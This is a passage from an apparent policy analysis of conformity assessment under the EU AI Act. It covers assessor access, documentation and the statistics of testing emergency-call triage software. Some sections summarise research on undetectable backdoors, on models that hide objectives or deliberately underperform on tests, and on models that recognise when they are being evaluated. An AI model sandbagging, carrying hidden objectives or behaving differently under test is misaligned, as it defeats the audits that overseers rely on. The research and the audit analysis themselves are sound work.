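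The Commission's manual on product rules recommends internal control, the lightest procedure, for simple, low-risk products, but the systems listed in Annex III are high-risk by definition. Internal control also depends on a standard that specifies which tests to run and what counts as a pass. A company that makes kettles can follow such a standard, but the emergency-call company has none.

Failures are also harder to notice. Someone who gets a shock from a kettle knows that the kettle did it, but if the software ranks a heart attack too low and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from a heart attack. Someone would have to compare hundreds of calls to find the pattern. Enforcement after release depends on authorities learning about failures, so it is a poor substitute for a prior check here. The argument is weaker for software that detects cheating in exams, because an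 accused student will usually complain.

### The record of outside assessors

The case for outside assessment assumes that assessors find what providers miss or hide. The best-known counterexample is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose breast implants were given to around 300,000 women worldwide. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. In 2013, a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

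A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the manufacturer's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it used the wrong silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts rejected her claim, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

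The PIP case shows that an assessor who reads files and makes announced visits can miss a fraud for a decade, while patients and surgeons take the certificate as reassurance. It does not show that self-assessment would have been better, since a company that deceives its assessor would also sign a false declaration. EU legislators responded to PIP by requiring unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced.

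That looks like a gap, because software is even easier to switch than silicone. A provider could show the notified body one version of a model and install another. But the switch is also easier to detect. An assessor can compute a digital fingerprint of the model it examined and compare it with the fingerprint of the model the customer is running, if the audit includes this check.

Outside assessors can fail even when a manufacturer commits no fraud. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with serious design flaws and found notified bodies willing to help it towards approval, even though its file described the flaws. A plausible explanation is that notified bodies compete for customers.

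An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can be fixed. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

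The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck a judgement about whether an AI system's accuracy is "appropriate". But the study is good evidence that independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and Annex VII usually leaves both to the provider. Article 75(1e) partly resembles the Gujarat arrangement, since the Commission entrusts the work to the notified body, although the provider pays. Extending that rule to all biometric systems would be a modest change and probably worthwhile.

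The Commission could also require outside assessment for more uses without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it use a delegated act to move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to all or part of the Annex VII procedure. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity requirement could become circular, because assessors have little reason to learn about emergency-call software while no provider needs them, and the Commission can then cite their inexperience as a reason to wait. The Commission could avoid this by starting with emergency triage alone, since relatively few companies are likely to sell such software and a few specialised assessors could meet the demand.

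## What documents and access an assessor needs

An assessor of a high-risk AI system starts with its technical documentation. Under internal control, the provider's own staff read it, and a market surveillance authority may read the same documentation years later. The documentation only describes the system, so an assessor who doubts the description may also need access to the data, the model, or the provider's development records.

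### The Annex IV file

Annex IV of the AI Act sets the minimum contents of the file. The table follows the text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page.

| Point | Contents, in brief | Question it lets an assessor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface, instructions | Which exact system is this, and what is it for? |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including other firms' models and tools | Who built which part? |
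| 2(b), (c) | Design logic, assumptions, trade-offs, architecture, computing resources | What does the system optimise, and at what cost? |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Do the data resemble the people and conditions the system will meet? |
| 2(e) | Human oversight measures | Can the user understand an output and correct it? |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Which later updates has the provider already accounted for? |
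| 2(g) | Test procedures, data, metrics, logs, and signed and dated reports | Did the system pass, and who vouches for the result? |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | What stops an outsider from tampering with it? |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable side effects | For whom, and when, does it work badly? |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Would a good score mean good results in use? |
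| 5 | Risk management system | What could go wrong, and what risk remains? |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Is this still the system that the provider tested? |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Which requirements still need their own proof? |
| 8 | EU declaration of conformity | Who takes legal responsibility? |
| 9 | Plan for monitoring after release | How would the provider notice a failure? |

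Points 2(g), 3 and 4 are the hardest to answer with generalities. Suppose the emergency-call company reports that its software ranks 96% of calls correctly. If cardiac arrests make up 1% of calls, the software could misrank every one of them and still reach that figure. Under point 4, the company would have to justify its choice of metric.

The provider signs the declaration of conformity only after the assessment, so point 8 of Annex IV can't be complete during it. Annex IV requires each item only "as applicable", so the provider can presumably add the declaration later. For a regulated product, the provider combines the AI file and the product's own documentation in a single set, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

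Ordinary project documentation is a poor substitute for this file. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) ran a tool over the documentation of two open-source systems, one for hiring and one for analysing medical scans. The tool looked for 44 facts that bear on a system's risk level under the Act, and failed to find 38 of them for one system and 39 for the other. It read only five files in total and no code, and some of the facts concern prohibited practices that a harmless project has no reason to mention. Even so, a company that starts with its developers' existing documents will probably have most of the work still to do.

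### Quality records and logs

Unlike the technical file, which covers one system, the quality management system covers how the company works. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen parts, including procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. In *prEN 18286*, the draft of the harmonised standard, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so customer satisfaction is not evidence of it. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's briefing, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

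A company can buy written procedures without following them, so an assessor learns more by choosing one past release and tracing it through the records to see which tests the procedure required, whether anyone ran them before the release, and who approved the result. If the company can't produce those records for a recent release, it mostly isn't following the procedure. Providers can check themselves first with the questionnaire in the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

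Logs show what the system did in use. Article 12 requires them to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The article's text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The online guide *Record-keeping* notes that other providers must work out for themselves what to record.

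For the emergency-call software, each log entry should probably include the model version, the transcript, the urgency score, the call's place in the queue and any change the dispatcher made. If the company logs only the final order, nobody can later tell whether the software or the dispatcher put a dying caller in tenth place. Before release, an assessor can run a few test calls and try to reconstruct each one from the log.

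Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An inquest may well start after that, so a control room would be wise to ask for a longer period in its contract.

### Simplified documents for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. Companies that choose it must use a form drawn up by the Commission, which notified bodies must accept. The form must still cover every element of Annex IV, so a small company may describe its testing more briefly than a large one but must still do the testing.

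The amended Article 63, in the Future of Life Institute copy, also lets small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could do. Small mid-caps and companies with partner or linked enterprises can't use this second option. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts a company may simplify. Article 17 still requires the rigour needed for the system to comply, which is sensible because a missed heart attack is equally serious whatever the size of the company that made the software.

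### How far a notified body may look

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out a notified body's access in three steps:

1. Under point 4.3, the body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, including remotely.
2. Under point 4.4, it may require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
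3. Under point 4.5, it may get access to "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It must give reasons, show that access is necessary, and have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets applies.

The notified body may also enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and it may retest certified systems in later audits. All these rights apply to biometric systems that a notified body assesses, and Article 43(3) extends them to AI in Section A products. They would cover the emergency-call software only if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessor.

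A provider's data sets can't show how the system handles cases missing from them. Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, expects its members to also need independent data sets for extra tests where necessary (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). For a system that handles emergency calls, the obvious source would be a control room that did not supply the training data.

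The Act also seems to contradict itself on sensitive data. Under the new Article 4a, a provider may exceptionally use data on traits such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. No other party may have access to those data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias. That is hard to reconcile with "full access" for the assessor. If the company tested whether its software ranks callers from ethnic minorities too low, a notified body might find a report of the test but no data to repeat it with. A court could decide that assessors don't count as "other parties", but the legislators should have said so in the article.

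### What public authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities have similar rights to documents and data, but different rights to the software. The table compares the rules on the European Commission's *Annex VII* and *Article 74* pages with the AI Office's powers under the new Article 75a.

| | Notified body | Market surveillance authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and data sets | Full access where relevant and necessary | Same | Same |
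| Trained model | Last resort, with reasons | No specific rule in Article 74 | May order access to the system |
| Source code | No specific rule | With reasons, if necessary and if other checks are exhausted or insufficient | Same as the authority |
| Premises | Where the provider designs, develops and tests | Inspections under general market surveillance law | May enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |

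The authority's right to source code is of limited use when a system learned from data, because the code mostly determines how the model is trained and run, while the parameters determine which caller comes first. To examine the model itself, the authority can also use general EU market surveillance law, which lets it demand technical information, buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

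The AI Office can begin with a "simple request". A company may decline to answer it, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer. If the company refuses, penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it does not answer. The Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors.

These powers would apply to emergency-call software if the company selling it had also developed the general-purpose model it is built on. The Office can enter only premises in the EU. Several of the largest developers have their main offices in the United States, so for them an order to give access to the system may matter more than the power to seal a room.

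### What each kind of access can reveal

Many checks require no access to the model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible checks into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, but five of its seven checks on robustness and accuracy are tests, for which the kind of access matters.

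An assessor with query access, often called black-box access, can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. For example, the assessor could play recordings of the same emergency in different accents to the emergency-call software and compare the scores. Such tests can prove that a fault exists, but finding none doesn't prove the software is free of faults, because the assessor tries only a tiny share of possible calls.

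*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this limit mathematically. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant one so that someone who can only query the model could not feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. For certain simpler kinds of model, even someone who sees the whole model and its training data could not detect the backdoor. Nobody can therefore promise that full access will reveal everything, though few providers are likely to plant such a backdoor.

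White-box access, or access to the model's internals, lets an assessor calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, instead of guessing. This could reveal, for instance, that the urgency score depends heavily on medical words, which a frightened child won't use. The assessor can also retrain a copy of the model to see what else it can do.

An assessor can learn from development records whether the test calls were also in the training data, how many versions failed before one passed, and which recordings the team left out.

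Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need both the internals and the records. Two later experiments support parts of that argument:

- In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only query access and failed.
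- In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. Investigators could not reliably tell which ones. Query tests failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that read the internals were more promising but still unreliable. Only further training consistently brought out full performance, and it sometimes improved honest models too.

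The Anthropic exercise involved one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the exercise can't show which mattered more. The sandbagging study is more relevant to general-purpose models with dangerous abilities than to call-ranking software, whose provider wants it to score well.

Annex VII's rule on data looks reasonable, because a notified body can see the data at the first step. Its rule on access to the model's internals is harder to defend. The body must first show that other methods are insufficient, but when only white-box methods can reveal a fault, the results from the other methods will look fine.

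### Trade secrets and security

Providers have fair reasons to limit access. The parameters and the data may be the most valuable things a company owns, and the company can't get a model back once it is stolen. A notified body may also work for the company's competitors. Recordings of emergency calls capture people in distress, and a list of a system's weaknesses would help an attacker.

The Act binds notified bodies and authorities to confidentiality, but information can still leak. It is safer for assessors to work on the provider's premises. American patent courts often use a similar arrangement, in which the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no network connection. This arrangement is slow, and it suits code better than a model that needs large servers.

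Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose remote access that lets assessors run white-box methods while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Because the developer operates those servers, it could watch which tests the assessor runs and adjust the system before the next round. The assessor should therefore compare the model's digital fingerprint at the start and end of the assessment.

These measures answer most of the objections for a small model that ranks calls. The security argument is stronger for the most capable general-purpose models, which many attackers would like to steal, so on-site work may be worth the delay for those models. Secrecy does not justify making access to the internals a last resort in either case, as long as the assessor never takes a copy away.

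### When another firm owns the model

If the emergency-call company estimates urgency with a large language model rented from another firm, it can test the combined system on its own calls. But it may not know what data the model was trained on, which failures its developer has already seen, or when a new version will replace it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the company usually can't see logs on the developer's side either. The company still has to complete the Annex IV file and sign the declaration.

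Article 53 of the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give such customers documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations, with an exemption for some open-source models. Article 25(4) goes further, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, by requiring a provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

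The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies listed in Article 25(4). It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by the same fines as breaches of a provider's other duties. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported both aims during the negotiations.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply general-purpose models. Read literally, this means a company that downloads such a model for free needs a written agreement with the developer, who may not know the company exists. The article does not specify how the company should get that agreement.

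Article 25(2) concerns a customer that becomes the provider of someone else's system, for example a control room that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking calls. The 2026 amendment lists what the chatbot's maker must then provide: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The maker can opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk use, so the control room should read the terms of service before adapting the chatbot. Otherwise it could take on all the provider's duties with very little of the evidence needed to assess compliance. The opt-out can hardly apply to a system that was high-risk from the start.

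Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. Schnurr thinks suppliers should have one, unless they knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Each of them would collect what it needs from its own suppliers. An AI agent may use web services that nobody chose in advance, and a provider can't sign agreements with companies it can't identify.

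That solution suits incidental services but is risky for the model at the centre of the system. If the company rents the model through a cloud platform, only the platform would owe it information, and Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) is largely silent on what the developer would then owe the platform. The article doesn't mention a direct contract, so developers should not count on his reading. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, though the views are his own.)

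His test for how much a provider may ask is more persuasive. Each request should serve a specific duty under the Act, and the supplier should disclose more about components that have more effect on the system's risks. A provider could ask far more questions about the language model that sets the urgency score than about the map that shows the caller's street.

For the most sensitive facts, such as security flaws, he suggests that the supplier inform a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the provider. He concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this. The company might also learn only that someone had checked the training data, and not whether the data included its callers' languages, which it needed to know.

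Trade secret protection is also uncertain. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. This looks like a numbering mistake, because paragraph 3 only determines who counts as the provider of AI in a product and requires no disclosure. The Act's preamble protects suppliers' secrets under paragraph 4, and a supplier would certainly cite it.

If an authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant, and must do so within 30 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The information goes to the authority, usually after release, so it doesn't help the company complete its file.

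### An evidence list for the emergency-call software

The company could use this list before it signs the declaration, and a control room could ask for the same items before it buys.

| Evidence | What it should contain | Common defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Which calls, languages and users; the exact release | The sales brochure promises more than the file |
| Design description | What the urgency score optimises; how the parts connect | The diagram predates the last redesign |
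| Data sheet | Source, dates and languages of calls; who labelled their urgency | Labels copy past dispatchers' decisions, mistakes included |
| Oversight | How a dispatcher sees and changes the ranking | It assumes that dispatchers have time to check |
| Test reports | Signed, dated results for each type of emergency and group of callers | One average hides the missed heart attacks |
| Security | Protection of the model, transcripts and queue | It covers the website but not the model |
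| Risk file | Hazards, measures taken and remaining risk | Someone wrote it after the design was final |
| Change record | Every model update and its effect on results | It lists software updates but not retraining |
| Standards | EN 18286, if applied, and the company's own solutions for the rest | It cites ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of conformity |
| Declaration | The system and version the company assessed | It names an earlier version |
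| Monitoring plan | Comparison of rankings with what crews and hospitals found | It relies on complaints |
| Quality records | Approvals and test records for this release | The procedure is a template that nobody followed |
| Logs | Score, model version and dispatcher's changes, with times | Only the final order survives |
| Supplier agreement | Known failures, test access and notice before model updates | The supplier may replace the model without notice |

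The company should settle the data sheet and the supplier agreement first. It can redraw a diagram in an afternoon, but relabelling thousands of calls takes months, and a supplier has less reason to negotiate once the product depends on its model.

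## Testing whether the system performs well enough

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure, so the company selling the emergency-call software must choose its own tests and pass marks and be ready to defend them. It must also state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the European Commission, in its request for harmonised standards, defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task. This is broader than the share of right answers. They identify four choices a provider has to make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Each choice affects which mistakes count most, and so who bears the risk. They expect the harmonised standard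 on accuracy and robustness to cover the procedure but leave these choices to providers. That seems right, since no single figure could suit both exam grading and face recognition.

### The metric and the pass mark

Figures from Copenhagen's ambulance service support the earlier warning about overall scores. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. The software classified about 97% of the calls correctly, but a program that never reported an arrest would have scored 99%.

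Testers therefore look at each kind of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of real cardiac arrests that the software recognises, and specificity is the share of other calls that it does not flag. The Copenhagen software had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers who had taken the calls (84.1% against 72.5%) but lower specificity (97.3% against 98.8%). It found 107 more arrests than the dispatchers and raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra arrest found. On these figures, the software is the better choice if missing an arrest is worse than raising 15 false alarms.

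A company that sets the level at which its software raises an alarm is weighing a death against an ambulance's wasted journey, even if nobody writes the trade-off down. Some people object to making this trade-off at all, but any alarm level implies one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document it. They also warn that combined scores, such as the F1 score, don't show which kind of mistake a system makes.

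Whether the software or the person performs better can depend on the metric. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies. In one of them, a model rated the urgency of 60.8% of cases correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. But the model underrated the urgency of 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. If a control room's main concern is to avoid leaving dying patients in the queue, its managers might reasonably keep the specialists.

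The pass mark is no easier to choose. Whether a system is "as good as a human" depends on which human it is compared with. In *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a 2018 systematic review, the sensitivity of dispatch systems for cardiac arrest ranged from 65.9% to 93.0%.

How well the system must perform also depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software for detecting skin cancer should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but could be less accurate if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Suppose the emergency-call company requires a sensitivity above 95%. That is higher than any result in the 2018 review, but the company could justify it by arguing that a low ranking may make a dispatcher less alert than no ranking would.

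### The right answers and the right calls

To score a test, the company needs reference labels, the answers it treats as correct. The Copenhagen researchers took their labels from the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. The registry is a better source than the dispatchers' judgements because it is based on what happened to the patient.

The study also left out recordings that were damaged or cut off within ten seconds. This is reasonable when testing whether the method works at all, but a company testing a product should include such calls, because the software may fail callers who collapse after a few words.

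No registry records how urgent each ambulance call was. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, handled this well when they tested software that ranks patients waiting for an ambulance in Sweden. They trained it to predict four outcomes, including hospital admission and transport with lights and sirens, but judged it by the National Early Warning Score, which is calculated from a patient's vital signs. The software therefore couldn't do well just by learning how ambulance crews tend to behave. The score is imperfect because crews usually measured it after a long wait, during which a patient's condition can change.

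The test calls should resemble those the control room will receive. If ten people ring about the same crash, all ten calls should go in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the software is tested on an emergency it was trained on. The company can sample calls so that each age group and each language has its proper share, but the sample may still include almost no elderly speakers of a particular language.

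The software's performance on calls with a language barrier deserves a separate test. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the Copenhagen software's errors in live use and found language barriers in 23% of the cardiac arrests it had missed. This figure isn't the software's failure rate on such calls, which also depends on how many of them it handled correctly, but it is a good reason to measure that rate.

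The company should also test the whole system on raw audio. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the best of three speech-recognition models made about 42 errors for every 100 words spoken. Software that ranks clean transcripts perfectly might do badly on transcripts with that many errors.

### How many calls are enough?

Suppose the company wants to show that its software fails less often than some rate p. If the true failure rate were exactly p, each test would succeed with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests would all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants this to be no greater than a, the risk it accepts of passing software that is not good enough:

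(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, which gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence (a = 0.05), the company needs 2,995 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.001. At this confidence level, when the failure-rate limit p is small, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p.

The 95% is a property of the test rather than the software, and means that software with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most one time in twenty.

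To show a sensitivity above 95%, the company must show that the software misses fewer than 5% of arrests. So p is 0.05, and the company needs 59 arrest calls with no misses, or 93 if it wants to allow one miss. The table assumes that 1% of calls concern an arrest.

| Arrest calls | Misses allowed | All calls needed, on average | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 95% | If it is 98% | If it is 99% |
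|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5,900 | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 9,300 | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 18,100 | 5% | 70% | 96% |

The smallest test costs the least, but software that really recognises 98% of arrests would fail it more often than not. A provider that is confident in its product should therefore pay for a larger one. Each test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that labelled everything a cardiac arrest would otherwise pass all three.

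Each language group needs its own 59 arrests. If 5% of callers speak a given language, finding that many would take about 118,000 calls, which is nearly a year's worth in Copenhagen. A smaller control room would have too few, so the company would have to combine recordings from several. If the company can find only ten arrests in a language and the software recognises them all, the test has shown a sensitivity above 74% for that group, and the company should report that figure.

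The formula is exact, but its assumptions often fail in practice:

- **The tests are independent.** Several calls about one collapse at a railway station are closer to one test than to several.
- **Future calls will be like the test calls.** A new wave of migration or a new illness can change what callers say and how they say it.
- **The labels are correct.** A death that no one recorded as a cardiac arrest can hide a miss.
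- **The company tests once.** If it tries ten versions that each have a true sensitivity of 95%, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes the 59-call test by luck.
- **The company sets the rules beforehand.** If it misses one arrest in 59 and then extends the test to 93, the risk of wrongly passing such software rises from 5% to about 7.5%.
- **The software stays the same.** Spangler and colleagues retrained their model twice during their trial, so their results do not describe a single version.

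An assessor can check the last three from the development records, if the company kept them.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so serious that even one in a million is too many. Suppose a fault in the software occasionally drops a call from the queue. To show that this happens less than once in a million calls, the company would need about three million calls with none dropped. Copenhagen handles about 130,000 calls a year, so reaching that number would take about 23 years.

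Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, a thousand computers would have to run continuously for more than 340 years without a failure to show that a system meets this target.

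Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and assuming that the versions won't all fail together. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and measuring how often they do so requires the same impossible amount of testing.

In the best-known example, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, and the manufacturer would probably change the software long before then.

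Formal verification can sometimes do better than testing because it proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input of a given kind, including inputs no one has thought to try. The emergency-call company could use it to prove that its queue never loses a call. Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 artificial neurons.

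Large language models are much bigger than that, but the main obstacle here is that nobody can define mathematically what a call about a cardiac arrest sounds like. Without that definition, nobody can prove that the software recognises every cardiac arrest. The company used machine learning because nobody could write one.

Testers can use simulation to produce rare events as often as they need. They can hire actors, add traffic noise to recordings, or use language models to play callers, as one study in the review by Lee and colleagues did. Simulation is good for discovering faults but poor for measuring how often they will happen, because simulated callers panic only in the ways their designers imagined, and nobody knows how frequent each scenario is in real life.

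A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one structured argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "the software does not make dying patients wait longer than they would without it". Narrower claims support it, for instance that the software recognises most arrests, that dispatchers correct many of its errors, and that the queue returns to order of arrival if the software stops. Each claim needs its own evidence and assumptions. The AI Act doesn't require a safety case, but one would make the technical documentation much easier to judge, because an assessor could go straight to the weakest claim.

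A safety case can also end up defending a conclusion that everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The best protection is probably to assign an outsider to look for flaws in the argument.

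### Does the software improve dispatchers' decisions?

The emergency-call software is meant to help a dispatcher, so testing it alone leaves out how the dispatcher responds to it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial in which the Copenhagen researchers tested the two together. The software analyzed live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever it detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

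The software detected arrests as well as it had on old recordings. It recognised 85.0% of them, against 77.5% for dispatchers. But its alerts barely helped the dispatchers. Among 654 confirmed arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert, and in 22 cases they failed to recognise an arrest even though the alert was on their screen.

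The most likely reason is that about four in five alerts were false. A dispatcher who has followed several false alerts in a row may well ignore the next one. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens, a trade-off many control rooms might accept.

Such alerts may still be useful. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points.

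The Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues, published in March 2026, is closer to the company's product. When an ambulance became free and several low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher could request the software's assessment of which patient was at highest risk. The software provided it in a random half of cases, and the dispatcher decided without it in the rest. The sickest patient got the ambulance in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

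Dispatchers followed the recommendation 81% of the time, perhaps because they had asked for it, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared without being requested. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have reached 72.2%.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The result was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that repeating their method of filling in missing data could put it on either side of the significance threshold. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the random draw when the first one left them without the software's help. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

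Lee and colleagues found only these two randomised trials, and neither tested whether more patients survived. None of the 11 studies that developed a new model tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Control rooms should therefore ask the company for results from their own dispatchers and callers, even if the software has done well in another city.

### Robustness

Article 15 also requires the system to cope with errors, faults and attacks. Buscemi and colleagues list several tests that an assessor could look for, and most are easy to apply to the emergency-call software:

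- **Stress testing:** the company sends in as many calls as a flood or a terrorist attack might produce, and checks whether the ranking slows down.
- **Fault injection:** it deliberately cuts the connection to the speech recogniser to see whether dispatchers still get a usable queue.
- **Red teaming:** people try to defeat the software, for instance by finding phrases that move a minor complaint to the top.
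- **Calibration:** of the calls to which the software gives an 80% chance of being serious, about 80% should turn out to be serious.

In the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only 75% of incoming calls because of downtime. If it recognised 85% of the arrests in those calls, it would have caught only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did. Downtime during a research project may not be typical of a finished product, but customers need to know a system's availability as well as its sensitivity.

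Cybersecurity testing should include attacks on the training data as well as on the network, even if the company relies on the Cyber Resilience Act to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

### Systems that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide to how a system will perform in real use if it behaves differently during testing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. A capable AI model could learn to tell tests from real use even if nobody intended it to.

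Language models can already recognise tests to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model did far better than chance, though worse than people, and models have improved a great deal since. A model that recognised a test could cheat in it, though it wouldn't necessarily do so.

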